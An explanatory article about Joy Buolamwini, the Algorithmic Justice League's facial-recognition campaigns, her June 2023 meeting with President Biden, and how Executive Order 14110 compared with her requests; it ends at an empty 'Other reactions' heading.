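# Joy Buolamwini's June 2023 meeting with President Biden and the Algorithmic Justice League's work with the White House on AI

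## Buolamwini, her organisation and White House AI policy before June 2023

On 20 June 2023 President Joe Biden met eight AI experts and advocates in San Francisco, including Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for showing that commercial software misreads the faces of dark-skinned women. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which researches and campaigns against harms from AI. Biden signed a wide-ranging executive order on AI four months later, so the meeting is a rare public example of a critic of the technology speaking to a president while he was still forming his policy on it.

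Buolamwini came to the subject more or less by accident while she was a master's student at the MIT Media Lab. She built a mirror that laid a digital image over the viewer's reflection, but its face-tracking software could not follow her face reliably until she put on a white mask. She told the story to the journalist Julia Angwin in The Markup's *Is the Face the Final Frontier of Privacy?* (2022). To check that the problem was not a fluke, she ran her profile photograph through several companies' systems. Many detected no face, and those that did labelled her male.

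Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) in 2016, while still a student. In *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), she described it as combining art and research. Alongside statistical audits, AJL produces what she calls evocative audits, which are meant to make people feel the harm done to a person. In her visual poem *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, for instance, software from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon misgenders Michelle Obama, Serena Williams and Oprah Winfrey. AJL's *Policy/Advocacy* page lists more conventional advocacy, including testimony to Congress, a letter urging Jeff Bezos to stop selling Amazon's face software to police, and support for Brooklyn tenants who opposed a facial recognition entry system.

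### How bias gets into face analysis, and what *Gender Shades* measured

Developers teach a model to recognise a woman's face by training it on a large set of labelled photographs, rather than by writing rules for what a woman's face looks like. The model's internal numbers start out more or less arbitrary. Whenever its output differs from the label, the training procedure adjusts those numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. After enough rounds, the model does well on new photographs, provided they resemble the ones used in training.

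Training usually reduces the *average* error over the whole training set. If one photograph in twenty-five shows a dark-skinned woman, mistakes on such women barely change the average, and the model has few examples from which to learn how much their faces vary. If the test set has the same skew, the overall accuracy still looks fine despite these mistakes.

Buolamwini's best-known study went after the test sets. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined three commercial products that sort faces into male and female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. (Timnit Gebru was then a researcher at Microsoft.) They assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament and with populations near opposite ends of the skin-colour range. A dermatologist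 settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They ran the tests in April and May 2017. The error rates, in per cent:

| Classifier | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
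| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for at least 61% of each product's mistakes. A less balanced set would have hidden much of this disparity. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, only 4.4% of the subjects were darker women and 59.4% were lighter men. If Microsoft's four error rates were weighted by IJB-A's proportions, its overall error rate would fall from 6.3% to about 2.2%, with no change in the error rate for darker women.

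Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poorer photographs explained the errors on African faces by looking separately at the South African members, who included both lighter and darker people and whose portraits were of good, consistent quality. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker women. The cause is less certain. A likely explanation is that the training data included too few darker women, but the study could not test this directly because none of the companies disclosed their data. They also suggested that skin colour might be standing in for facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training sets.

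Sorting faces by sex is also a different task from facial recognition in the strict sense, which matches a face to an identity. For that task, the evidence came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which reported differences by race, sex and age in 2019. By then the 2017 figures were out of date. Buolamwini told The Markup about a follow-up study with Deborah Raji, then an AJL intern, in which the original companies had narrowed their gaps but still did worst on dark-skinned women. She said Amazon, tested for the first time, had a gap as large as its worst competitors' the year before.

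### The tax authority and the selfie

In early 2022 AJL challenged the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) over a new sign-in for certain online services, to be run by a private company, ID.me. The IRS had announced the previous November that taxpayers would have to use it from summer 2022, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS backs away from facial recognition*. CNN's Metz reported in *Activists pushed the IRS to drop facial recognition* that users submit a picture of a photo ID and then take a video selfie, and software compares the two.

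Buolamwini published *The IRS Should Stop Using Facial Recognition* in *The Atlantic* in the last week of January, accusing ID.me of playing with words. Checking a face against one claimed identity (one-to-one) and searching for a face among many (one-to-many) are both usually called facial recognition. In its white paper, ID.me used the term only for the second, which let the company suggest that it did not do facial recognition at all. The distinction matters because, in a one-to-many search, every extra face in the database is another chance of a false match.

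A reversal by ID.me helped her case. Tech Policy Press' *Want to Access Your Taxes Online?* recounts that the company's chief executive, Blake Hall, stated on 24 January that it did no one-to-many matching, then disclosed two days later that it did. ID.me said it searched an internal database to catch identity thieves.

Accuracy was only part of the complaint. Buolamwini also held that governments should never require people to use biometric technology to get public services, and a fairer algorithm would not resolve that objection.

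She was far from alone:

- The digital rights group Fight for the Future, AJL and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) launched a petition in late January, demanding that the plan be cancelled and investigated, as announced in Fight for the Future's *Grassroots pressure from rights groups mounts as Treasury considers other options* (2022).
- The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had been filing records requests about ID.me's state contracts since the summer of 2021.
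- Republicans on the Senate Finance Committee wrote to the IRS commissioner on 3 February, according to Thomson Reuters' *Under Pressure from Congress, The IRS won’t use Facial Recognition*. Senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, objected as well.

On 7 February the IRS (2022) announced that it would "transition away" from the third-party face check over the coming weeks. A week later AJL joined a coalition of more than 40 groups, led by EPIC (2022), in urging other federal and state agencies to drop ID.me too. On 21 February, however, the IRS (2022) kept the selfie as an option, with new rules for deleting the images, and let taxpayers choose a live video interview with no biometric data instead. AJL later ran a campaign to hold the IRS to its February promise.

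It is impossible to say how much of this was AJL's doing. The commissioner, Chuck Rettig, acknowledged "the concerns that have been raised" without saying whose, and the senators' letter had arrived only four days earlier. The episode does show that Buolamwini could turn research into a public campaign with allies in both parties.

*IRS Was Wrong to Give In to Hysteria* (2022), published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that face checks work because a face is hard to impersonate, even though it isn't secret, and that the software tests whether the selfie is live. The IRS was trying to stop billions of dollars of fraud every year. ID.me said its system let in people with no credit history, whom older online checks had shut out. These are good reasons to offer a face check, but weaker reasons to require one. The alternative also has to work. When the automated sign-up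 failed for the security writer Brian Krebs that January, he faced a wait of three hours and 27 minutes for a video call.

AJL made the same argument again the next year. In April 2023 it joined comments on NIST's draft identity guidelines (Center for Democracy & Technology, *CDT Joined by AJL, Researchers in NIST Comments Furthering Equity and Privacy*). On 8 June, twelve days before the San Francisco meeting, AJL and six other groups wrote to three senior officials about a planned executive order on benefits fraud (separate from the October 2023 order on AI). The letter, which the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) published, went to Gene Sperling, a senior adviser to Biden; Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); and Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies.

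The groups acknowledged that face checks can bring benefits and that some algorithms had become less biased, but still asked the administration not to encourage agencies to rely on face checks. Roughly a quarter of Americans had no broadband at home, blind applicants may be unable to take a usable selfie, and people can't replace their face after a data breach as they would a password.

### The Blueprint and the February 2023 order

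By then the White House had its own statement of principles. On 4 October 2022 OSTP released the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which set out five protections for people affected by automated systems:

1. **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test a system before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.
2. **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** A system should not treat people unjustifiably worse because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.
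3. **Data privacy.** People should have a say in how others use data about them.
4. **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
5. **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** Where appropriate, people should be able to opt out and deal with a human being.

The IRS video interview is roughly what the fifth protection looks like in practice.

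The White House's *About this Document* describes the Blueprint as "non-binding" and not US government policy. Agencies did not have to comply with it, nobody could sue under it, and it did not restrict lawful police, intelligence or national security work.

The documents only partly show whether AJL helped to write the Blueprint. *Listening to the American People*, the White House's account of the consultation behind it, lists the 130 organisations and individuals who answered OSTP's request for information on biometric technologies. Buolamwini is listed under her own name, but AJL is not listed. AJL is also missing from the list of groups that OSTP met, although that list may be incomplete. Gebru spoke on one of the six public panels, and Hall, of ID.me, spoke on another.

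So there is a record of Buolamwini contributing evidence, but none of AJL doing so as an organisation. Metz also reported that Buolamwini sent OSTP a letter about ID.me with a heavily annotated copy of the company's white paper. The letter may be her response, since the deadline was in mid-January 2022, but Metz did not date it.

Her influence on the text is even harder to trace. Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues (2022) condensed more than 1,000 pages of responses for OSTP in *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP’s Request for Information*, and deliberately attributed nothing to particular submitters. They found that respondents of all kinds asked the government to prevent bias and give people control of their own data. Buolamwini wanted both, as did dozens of others.

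On 16 February 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14091 on racial equity. It directed federal agencies to advance equity when they design, buy or use AI, to consult their civil rights offices on those decisions, and to look for ways to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. This made the Blueprint's second protection a binding duty for government departments. The order put no duties on private companies and, like most executive orders, gave individuals no right to enforce it in court.

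### Spring 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought a different set of people to the White House. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives there: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google's parent, Alphabet. Biden joined the meeting briefly. The administration also promised that OMB would publish draft rules on the government's own use of AI.

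Meanwhile, a public dispute over AI priorities had begun. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. The reasoning is that humanity could not recover from extinction, so safeguards must be ready before dangerous systems are.

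Gebru and three colleagues had already given the opposing view in March, in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the harm comes from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data, and that talk of hypothetical future machines draws attention away from it. One can hold both worries at once, as the organisers of the extinction statement pointed out. The two sides mostly disagreed over which should get lawmakers' limited time.

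Before leaving for San Francisco, Buolamwini wrote on Twitter that she wanted to discuss "harms already impacting everyday people". Amy Goodman read the post out in Democracy Now!'s *Joy Buolamwini on AI Risks*. Buolamwini's examples were mortgages and housing, medical treatment, and surveillance at work.

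## The San Francisco meeting of 20 June 2023

The public saw four minutes of the meeting, according to the timings in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023* (Gangitano, 2023), a log that a reporter for The Hill kept for the White House press corps. Reporters entered a room at the Fairmont Hotel at 1:12 pm, Biden began speaking a minute later, and the reporters left at 1:17. His motorcade left at 2:50, so the closed part lasted at most 93 minutes. Biden left about half an hour behind schedule, but it is unclear whether the conversation ran over or something else delayed him.

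The White House gave reporters a list of ten people in the room besides Biden. Two were officials: Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, and Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, left in the same motorcade but wasn't on the list. The other eight were the guests:

| Guest | Position | Main subject, by their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Joy Buolamwini | Founder of AJL | Harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests |
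| Jennifer Doudna | Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Berkeley | No known account |
| Oren Etzioni | Former head of the Allen Institute for AI | Election misinformation |
| Tristan Harris | Co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology | Truth, trust and democracy |
| Sal Khan | Founder of Khan Academy, which offers online lessons | A television interview, with no published transcript |
| Fei-Fei Li | Computer scientist at Stanford | Public investment in AI research |
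| Rob Reich | Political scientist at Stanford | Public investment in AI research |
| Jim Steyer | Founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group | Young people |

The White House does not seem to have explained individual invitations. An official quoted in TheBlaze's *Biden meets with AI experts to discuss potential bias and prejudice risks* said in general terms that some guests had been outspoken about AI's effects on "jobs, children, bias and prejudice", and that others understood its benefits for education and medicine. Buolamwini fits the first description. AJL's joint letter on face checks had gone to Prabhakar twelve days earlier, but nothing connects it to the invitation.

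No AI company attended. The Washington Post's description of the guests as critics of Big Tech was only partly right, since Li had led AI work at Google Cloud and sat on Twitter's board, and Khan's organisation was building a product with AI. Biden was also in California to raise money. The day before, he had attended a fundraiser co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a director of Microsoft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'*.

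The White House was already planning executive action on AI before the meeting, though the guests may have influenced what went into the October order. The White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023), a round-up of press coverage, includes a Politico report that the chief of staff's office was meeting several times a week on AI. CNN reported the same day that officials were preparing several actions, including executive orders.

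### Biden's opening remarks

The president told the guests that he had "a lot to learn" (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*). He expected more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty, and thought AI could help with teaching, disease and climate change.

Biden mentioned bias twice. The first mention was in a list of commitments: protecting privacy, addressing bias and disinformation, and making sure that AI systems are safe before their release. He then cited his February order, which he said directed his Cabinet to "root out bias in the design and use of AI". He also said that his administration had "proposed an AI Bill of Rights" to build protections into systems from the start. That description was generous, because the Blueprint was not binding.

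On privacy, Biden wanted Congress to strictly limit the collection of personal data, ban advertising targeted at children, and require companies to put health and safety first. He cited social media as an example of what happens without safeguards. He also announced that Vice President Harris would meet civil rights and consumer groups the following month.

The White House transcript contains nothing about facial recognition or the police. Biden's privacy proposals were mostly about companies, whereas AJL's recent campaigns had been about government agencies that scan people's faces, so Buolamwini had something to add to his proposals. As reporters left, they shouted questions about the guilty plea of Biden's son.

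### What the guests said afterwards

No transcript of the closed part is public. Six guests have described it, and each mostly described their own contribution.

Buolamwini came away hopeful. In Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*, broadcast two days later, she said the conversation had started with AI's effects on real people, not just what the technology can do. Asked what she had discussed with Biden, she gave three examples: the wrongful arrest of a man named Robert Williams, hiring software that repeats sexist decisions while looking neutral, and inaccurate algorithms that deprive people of life-saving health care. She moved quickly from the meeting to her general case, so she may not have discussed all three with him. Harris's account supports the first example. In KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*, an NPR interview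 from the same week, he linked her with the discussion of discrimination and false identification by face recognition.

She gave another version in November, when NPR's *Fresh Air* asked for her most urgent message to Biden at the roundtable. According to the transcript in WFDD's *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, she replied that she challenges him to have the US lead on "biometric rights", her term for people's control over the use of their face, voice and other bodily data, including the right to refuse. The answer is weak evidence of her exact words in June, because she spoke in the present tense and went on to praise the October order, though she may well have used the term at the roundtable.

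Harris said he had focused on truth, trust and democracy. He cited a fake video in which Biden announced a military draft and a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, and argued that such fakes can move the stock market as well as mislead voters. Etzioni told GeekWire that the group had discussed extreme misinformation around elections. A flood of it is hard to spot and stop before people vote, and American elections are close enough for it to change the result. Steyer told the Los Angeles Times that Biden had talked about AI and democracy. Steyer himself said that young people could be the big winners or losers, since AI might worsen their mental health problems.

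Li and Reich wanted money for research. In an article for their institute, Stanford HAI (2023), they wrote that they had told Biden this was "America's moonshot moment for AI" and that the government should invest as it had in NASA. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, which companies have and universities don't. In 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academia three.
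2. Researchers follow the resources and the salaries. About 65% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry and fewer than 1% into government.
3. The government should therefore give academics computing power through a proposed National AI Research Resource. Britain's plan for a public research cloud was five times as large as the American one.

In *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden's AI Meeting*, Li also proposed national laboratories modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. She had a stake in this, having served on the federal task force for the research resource. The point about resources still holds, and it matters to critics too, because outsiders without computing power can do little to study the largest models. But the two professors also warned that stifling innovation could hand leadership to another country, a worry Buolamwini did not raise in her own account.

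The accounts agree on some points. Harris, Etzioni and Steyer all remembered misinformation or democracy as a theme. Several guests reported talk of a moonshot, and Etzioni said Biden was especially keen on using AI against cancer. Reich, Etzioni and Steyer all found the president engaged, but this is weak evidence because a president's guests seldom say publicly that he was bored.

Li and Reich wrote nothing about discrimination or policing, and when Buolamwini spoke to Democracy Now!, she did not mention elections or research budgets. These omissions don't necessarily hide a disagreement, since each guest probably had little time to speak. Etzioni said every guest had a chance to speak, but splitting the 93 minutes equally among the eight guests would have given each less than 12 minutes, even if Biden and the officials had said nothing.

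None of the six reported any discussion of human extinction, although the statement on that risk had come out only three weeks before the meeting. When the NPR interviewer asked Harris about it, he gave his own view of the stakes.

Khan spoke about the meeting on NBC Bay Area's *A closer look* (2023) that evening, but the station's written summary mentions only his organisation's AI learning tool, Khanmigo. Doudna seems to have published nothing about the meeting.

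### The arrest of Robert Williams

Buolamwini's main example of a present harm was a 2020 case in which Detroit police arrested Williams, who is Black, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. They arrested him at his home in front of his wife, two young daughters and neighbours. By Buolamwini's account, he spent 30 hours in custody, sleeping on a cold slab with a filthy tap for water. Officers questioned him the next day, told him that the computer "must have gotten it wrong", and eventually let him go. Democracy Now! called it the first known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States, while the Algorithmic Justice League says it may be the first.

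The police used a one-to-many search, in which even a very accurate system can go wrong. If a system mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million licence photographs would turn up about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database. When Williams accepted an award from AJL, he said that anyone with a driver's licence or state ID is, in effect, in a photo line-up.

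According to the Algorithmic Justice League's summary of a 2019 NIST study, facial recognition algorithms falsely identified African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

Buolamwini later added other cases. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, and Randal Reid over a crime in a state he had never visited. Buolamwini told WFDD's listeners that Woodruff, Reid, Williams and another man, Nijeer Parks, are all dark-skinned. The pattern fits her argument, but these are only the cases that became public, so nobody can tell from them how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

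Police officers arrested Woodruff, and Buolamwini blamed the arrest partly on people who trusted a machine over common sense. Possible responses include improving the software and forbidding police to arrest someone based on a match alone.

Neither would satisfy her completely. She also argued that a perfectly accurate system would be dangerous because it would let the state identify people wherever they go. Such a system would have spared Williams a night in jail, but it would also have made him easier to track. His arrest is therefore good evidence for her complaint about errors, but her argument against surveillance needs other evidence.

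### Her worry about AI in schools

Buolamwini had one reservation about the roundtable. She told Democracy Now! she was concerned that someone had "expressed excitement about using AI for education". She didn't say who. Khan is the obvious guess, but Biden had also spoken in his opening remarks about changing how people teach and learn.

Buolamwini objected to how companies make the models behind the teaching tools, not to how well the tools teach. The companies don't disclose their training data, so a school can't find out whether a model has learned from stereotypes or from work taken without permission. They also need people to read and label toxic material, and some of these workers had described earning one or two dollars an hour for what she called "really traumatic work". She concluded that the foundations of these systems need "a start-over".

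That is a very large demand. Companies could publish their data and pay labellers properly without throwing their models away. But neither step would give people back the chance to refuse the use of their work, which is probably why Buolamwini wanted to go further. She wasn't against AI as such, and when asked whether she saw any benefits, she said ethical systems that help with medical breakthroughs would be worth developing.

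### What Buolamwini asked for

Buolamwini made several specific requests in interviews over the following months, but she may not have put them to Biden in San Francisco. Harris told KALW's listeners that the meeting did not focus on specific regulatory proposals. He had discussed such proposals with officials on other occasions, and gave the example of making companies liable for harms their models lead to, so that they have a financial reason to slow down.

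Two days after the meeting, Buolamwini urged the administration to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding, first through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and then by pushing for a federal law. OMB can set rules for how government departments use AI, but regulating private landlords and employers takes an act of Congress. The administration had already promised in May to release draft OMB rules, so she was partly asking it to keep that promise.

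Buolamwini wanted the government to halt the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) pilot of facial recognition at checkpoints in 25 airports. She distinguished the pilot from services such as CLEAR, where travellers choose to sign up for a biometric check. By her reading of the TSA's roadmap, the agency planned to make face scans the default and possibly share the data with other agencies. A traveller about to miss a flight can't easily refuse a scan, and she called the time saved "convenient shackles". AJL had just begun collecting travellers' experiences.

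In TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*, published later in 2023, Buolamwini called on Congress to pass the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. The bill would have barred federal agencies from using the technology without explicit permission from Congress, and withheld some federal grants from state and local authorities that used it. She presented it as a way to prevent more false arrests. City police had arrested Williams, so the bill would have affected cases like his mainly through the threat of losing grants.

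The moratorium goes well beyond the Blueprint. Under the Blueprint's principles, an agency could still scan faces if it tested the software, told people about it and offered a human alternative. A moratorium would make the agency stop scanning before it justified the practice to Congress. Buolamwini supported both, which is consistent if the Blueprint is seen as a minimum for AI in general and facial recognition as a special case.

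After Biden signed the October order, Buolamwini called for a federal guarantee that nobody has to hand over face data to get government services, in Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI*. The alternative, such as a visit to a post office, would have to be convenient enough to be a real choice. When Syed (2023) asked her in *'Unmasking AI' and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* what governments were missing, she answered that most AI policy discussions leave out redress for people a system has already harmed.

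She preferred legislation because of her experience with technology companies. She told TIME that Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had all stopped providing facial recognition to law enforcement after AJL's research, but told Syed, more carefully, that they had stepped back "in varying capacities". A company that stops voluntarily can start again. As evidence that laws work, she cited Facebook, which deleted more than a billion faceprints after a $650 million settlement under an Illinois privacy law.

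Her other model was the European Union. In June, and again in TIME, she praised its planned AI Act, then still under negotiation, for banning the live use of facial recognition in public spaces. The final law, adopted in 2024, is weaker than she described. It restricts live identification by police but lets governments allow it for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack and locating suspects in serious crimes.

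## From the meeting to the executive order of October 2023

When Buolamwini reached San Francisco, the office of Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was already planning federal action on AI. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the meeting that the administration also wanted companies to make commitments about AI's risks. A White House official described Biden's trip as part of that process, according to MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*.

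Outside groups were already pushing for an executive order. In April the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, asked for one that would put the Blueprint into force, Axios reported in *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023). On 13 June a coalition of civil rights and technology groups wrote to three senior officials, including Arati Prabhakar, calling for "a whole-of-government approach" to AI's effects on people's rights. The letter is on the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights website as *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*.

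### July to October

Biden had said in San Francisco that Vice President Harris would meet civil rights and consumer groups. She did so on 12 July, according to a photo caption in Talking Points Memo's *Biden’s Executive Order Puts Civil Rights In The Middle*. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) lists ten participants, including the heads of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and AARP, which represents older Americans. Neither Buolamwini nor AJL is on the list, but the Center for Democracy & Technology and Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, attended. Both groups worked with AJL that year.

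The participants told Harris about scammers who use AI against older people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and trackers that push warehouse workers to skip breaks. Buolamwini had raised the problem of sexist hiring software with the administration three weeks earlier.

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies and confirmed that it was working on an executive order. Maya Wiley, who runs the Leadership Conference, responded in its *AI Companies’ Voluntary Commitment to Implementing Safeguards Is Important First Step* (2023) that the country needed "real oversight, transparency and accountability". Buolamwini similarly told Syed later that legislation has to go beyond what companies volunteer to do.

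AJL put its own requests in writing on 7 August, in a joint letter to Biden and Harris with four other groups, Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023). They sent copies to Zients, Prabhakar, Shalanda Young of OMB, Biden's deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and his domestic policy adviser Neera Tanden. Surprisingly, given AJL's other campaigns, the letter contains nothing about facial recognition. It is about testing for discrimination, and the groups wanted Biden to:

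- direct agencies to consider ways to encourage or require companies to test their systems regularly in areas such as housing and employment;
- direct agencies to look for ways to make companies search for less discriminatory versions of their models;
- set up an office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to detect algorithmic discrimination, much as undercover testers already catch landlords who turn away Black tenants;
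- have OMB require both the testing and the search for better models when agencies use AI themselves.

Developers can often train several models on the same data that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and it is the basis for searching for a better model. Suppose a lender tries two models on the same 1,000 applicants and each makes 100 mistakes, but one wrongly rejects 60 Black applicants and the other wrongly rejects 30. The lender could switch to the fairer model without losing accuracy, but it would have to search for that model first, and an audit that only measures the disparity doesn't require that search.

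The groups wrote that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model "almost always exists". Such a model may still be expensive for a company to find, and the remaining disparity may not be small.

Other campaigners were writing to the White House at the same time. On 3 August a coalition asked Biden to make the Blueprint's five protections the centrepiece of the order, according to the Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public* (2023). The American Civil Liberties Union wrote to Harris the same day in *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023). On 5 September the Center for American Progress (2023) and its allies repeated the request about the Blueprint.

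In October, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal led colleagues in making the same request. Their *Letter to the Administration on the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (Office of Senator Markey, 2023) cites in its footnotes the September coalition letter and *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face software. Markey and Jayapal also sponsored the facial recognition moratorium that Buolamwini supported.

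Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* that, according to Reed, Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. At Camp David, he and Reed watched a Tom Cruise film about a rogue AI, which added to his worries. On 26 October, Biden reviewed the final text with his aides in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

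### How the order worked

Biden signed the order on 30 October, and the Federal Register published it as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Most of the text instructs federal officials to carry out specific tasks, usually with deadlines of 30 days to a year. Biden used "shall" for departments under his direct control but only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to act.

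The main duty on private companies rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that presidents use in wars and other emergencies. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mostly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full capacity, such a cluster would take just under 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

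Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report results on biological weapons, hacking, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. Discrimination was not on this interim list, although the order's definition of red-teaming covers it. Face recognition models are far too small to reach the threshold, so these duties would not have applied to the products tested in *Gender Shades*.

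The executive order's reporting section required companies to hand over information but gave the government no power to stop a release. Biden overstated the requirement when he said companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe "before allowing them to be used" (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023).

The civil rights provisions covered three areas that Buolamwini and her allies cared about:

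- **Housing.** The housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on how tenant screening can break the law, for instance through the use of eviction and criminal records. Biden also encouraged two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias.
- **Benefits.** The health department had 180 days to publish a plan for the automated systems that states use to run its benefit programmes. The plan was to cover notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials, and appeals to a human being. The agriculture department had to issue similar guidance for its own programmes.
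- **Criminal justice.** The attorney general had a year to report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance, crime prediction and forensic work. The report had to recommend safeguards and limits, but also identify where AI could make policing more efficient and accurate.

The instruction to OMB had more force. OMB had 150 days to issue rules for agencies' own use of AI, with minimum safeguards for systems that affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards were to include, "where appropriate", practices drawn partly from the Blueprint: consulting the public, checking data quality, reducing discrimination, giving notice, monitoring systems in use, and offering human consideration and remedies after an adverse decision. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer. National security systems were exempt.

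### Buolamwini's requests and her verdict

The table compares the order with what Buolamwini asked for in interviews and what AJL asked for in its August letter. A request counts as "not met" if the order produced only a report, a meeting or recommendations.

| Request | Result | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Make the Blueprint binding through OMB | Partly met | OMB to require practices drawn from it, "where appropriate" (section 10.1) |
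| Halt the TSA's face scans | Not met | None |
| Stop federal use of facial recognition unless Congress allows it | Not met | Report on AI in criminal justice (7.1) |
| Let people refuse face scans for government services | Not met | Human consideration, but only after an adverse decision (10.1) |
| Redress for people harmed | Partly met | Remedies for adverse agency decisions (10.1); a system for recording AI errors in health care (8) |
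| Consent and pay for creators | Not met | Recommendations on copyright (5.2) |
| Test agencies' own AI for discrimination | Met | OMB to require it, "where appropriate" (10.1) |
| Get companies to test theirs | Partly met | Two regulators encouraged to consider it for lenders (7.3) |
| Make companies search for less discriminatory models | Not met | None |
| New anti-discrimination office at the Justice Department | Not met | Meeting of federal civil rights offices (7.1) |

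The missing right to refuse matters most for AJL's campaigns. A traveller who dislikes face scans needs a choice before the scan. A human reviewer would have nothing to reconsider, because the traveller has not received an adverse decision.

Buolamwini was fairly positive about the order. The next day she told Marketplace that it was "quite comprehensive" and gave Congress a roadmap. She thought AI needed a comprehensive approach because it affects so many areas at once. In her *Fresh Air* interview, she welcomed the Blueprint's protections against discrimination and its human fallbacks. But she cautioned that everything would depend on how the agencies carried out the order. She wanted civil rights groups and young people to help with that, since companies that advise on their own regulation will tend to favour themselves.

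Her main criticism was that the order lacked the guarantee she wanted against compulsory face scans. The TSA planned to expand its face scans from a couple of dozen airports to more than 400, and travellers were telling AJL that they hadn't known they could refuse. She called this "coerced consent, or uninformed consent, at best".

She also said at an event in New York that the order fell short on redress, according to CNBC's *Biden’s AI order didn’t go far enough to address fairness* (2023). Marketplace reported her view that systems for recording harmful incidents would help. The order's health care provision was a start on such a system, but recording errors doesn't compensate anyone. AJL had begun building its own platform where people could report harm from AI.

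Buolamwini's point about creators was newer. She had just written a book and recorded its audio version, and she wanted consent, compensation, control and credit for people whose work trains AI. The order only asked for recommendations on copyright, after a study by the Copyright Office. It also told the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labelling AI-generated content. A label can warn listeners that a voice is fake, but it doesn't give speakers the power to stop others from copying their voices, which is part of what Buolamwini means by biometric rights.

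She told Syed that the order mostly affected government agencies and areas that depend on federal money. For private landlords, it could at most clarify how existing laws such as the Fair Housing Act apply to their software.

### Other reactions

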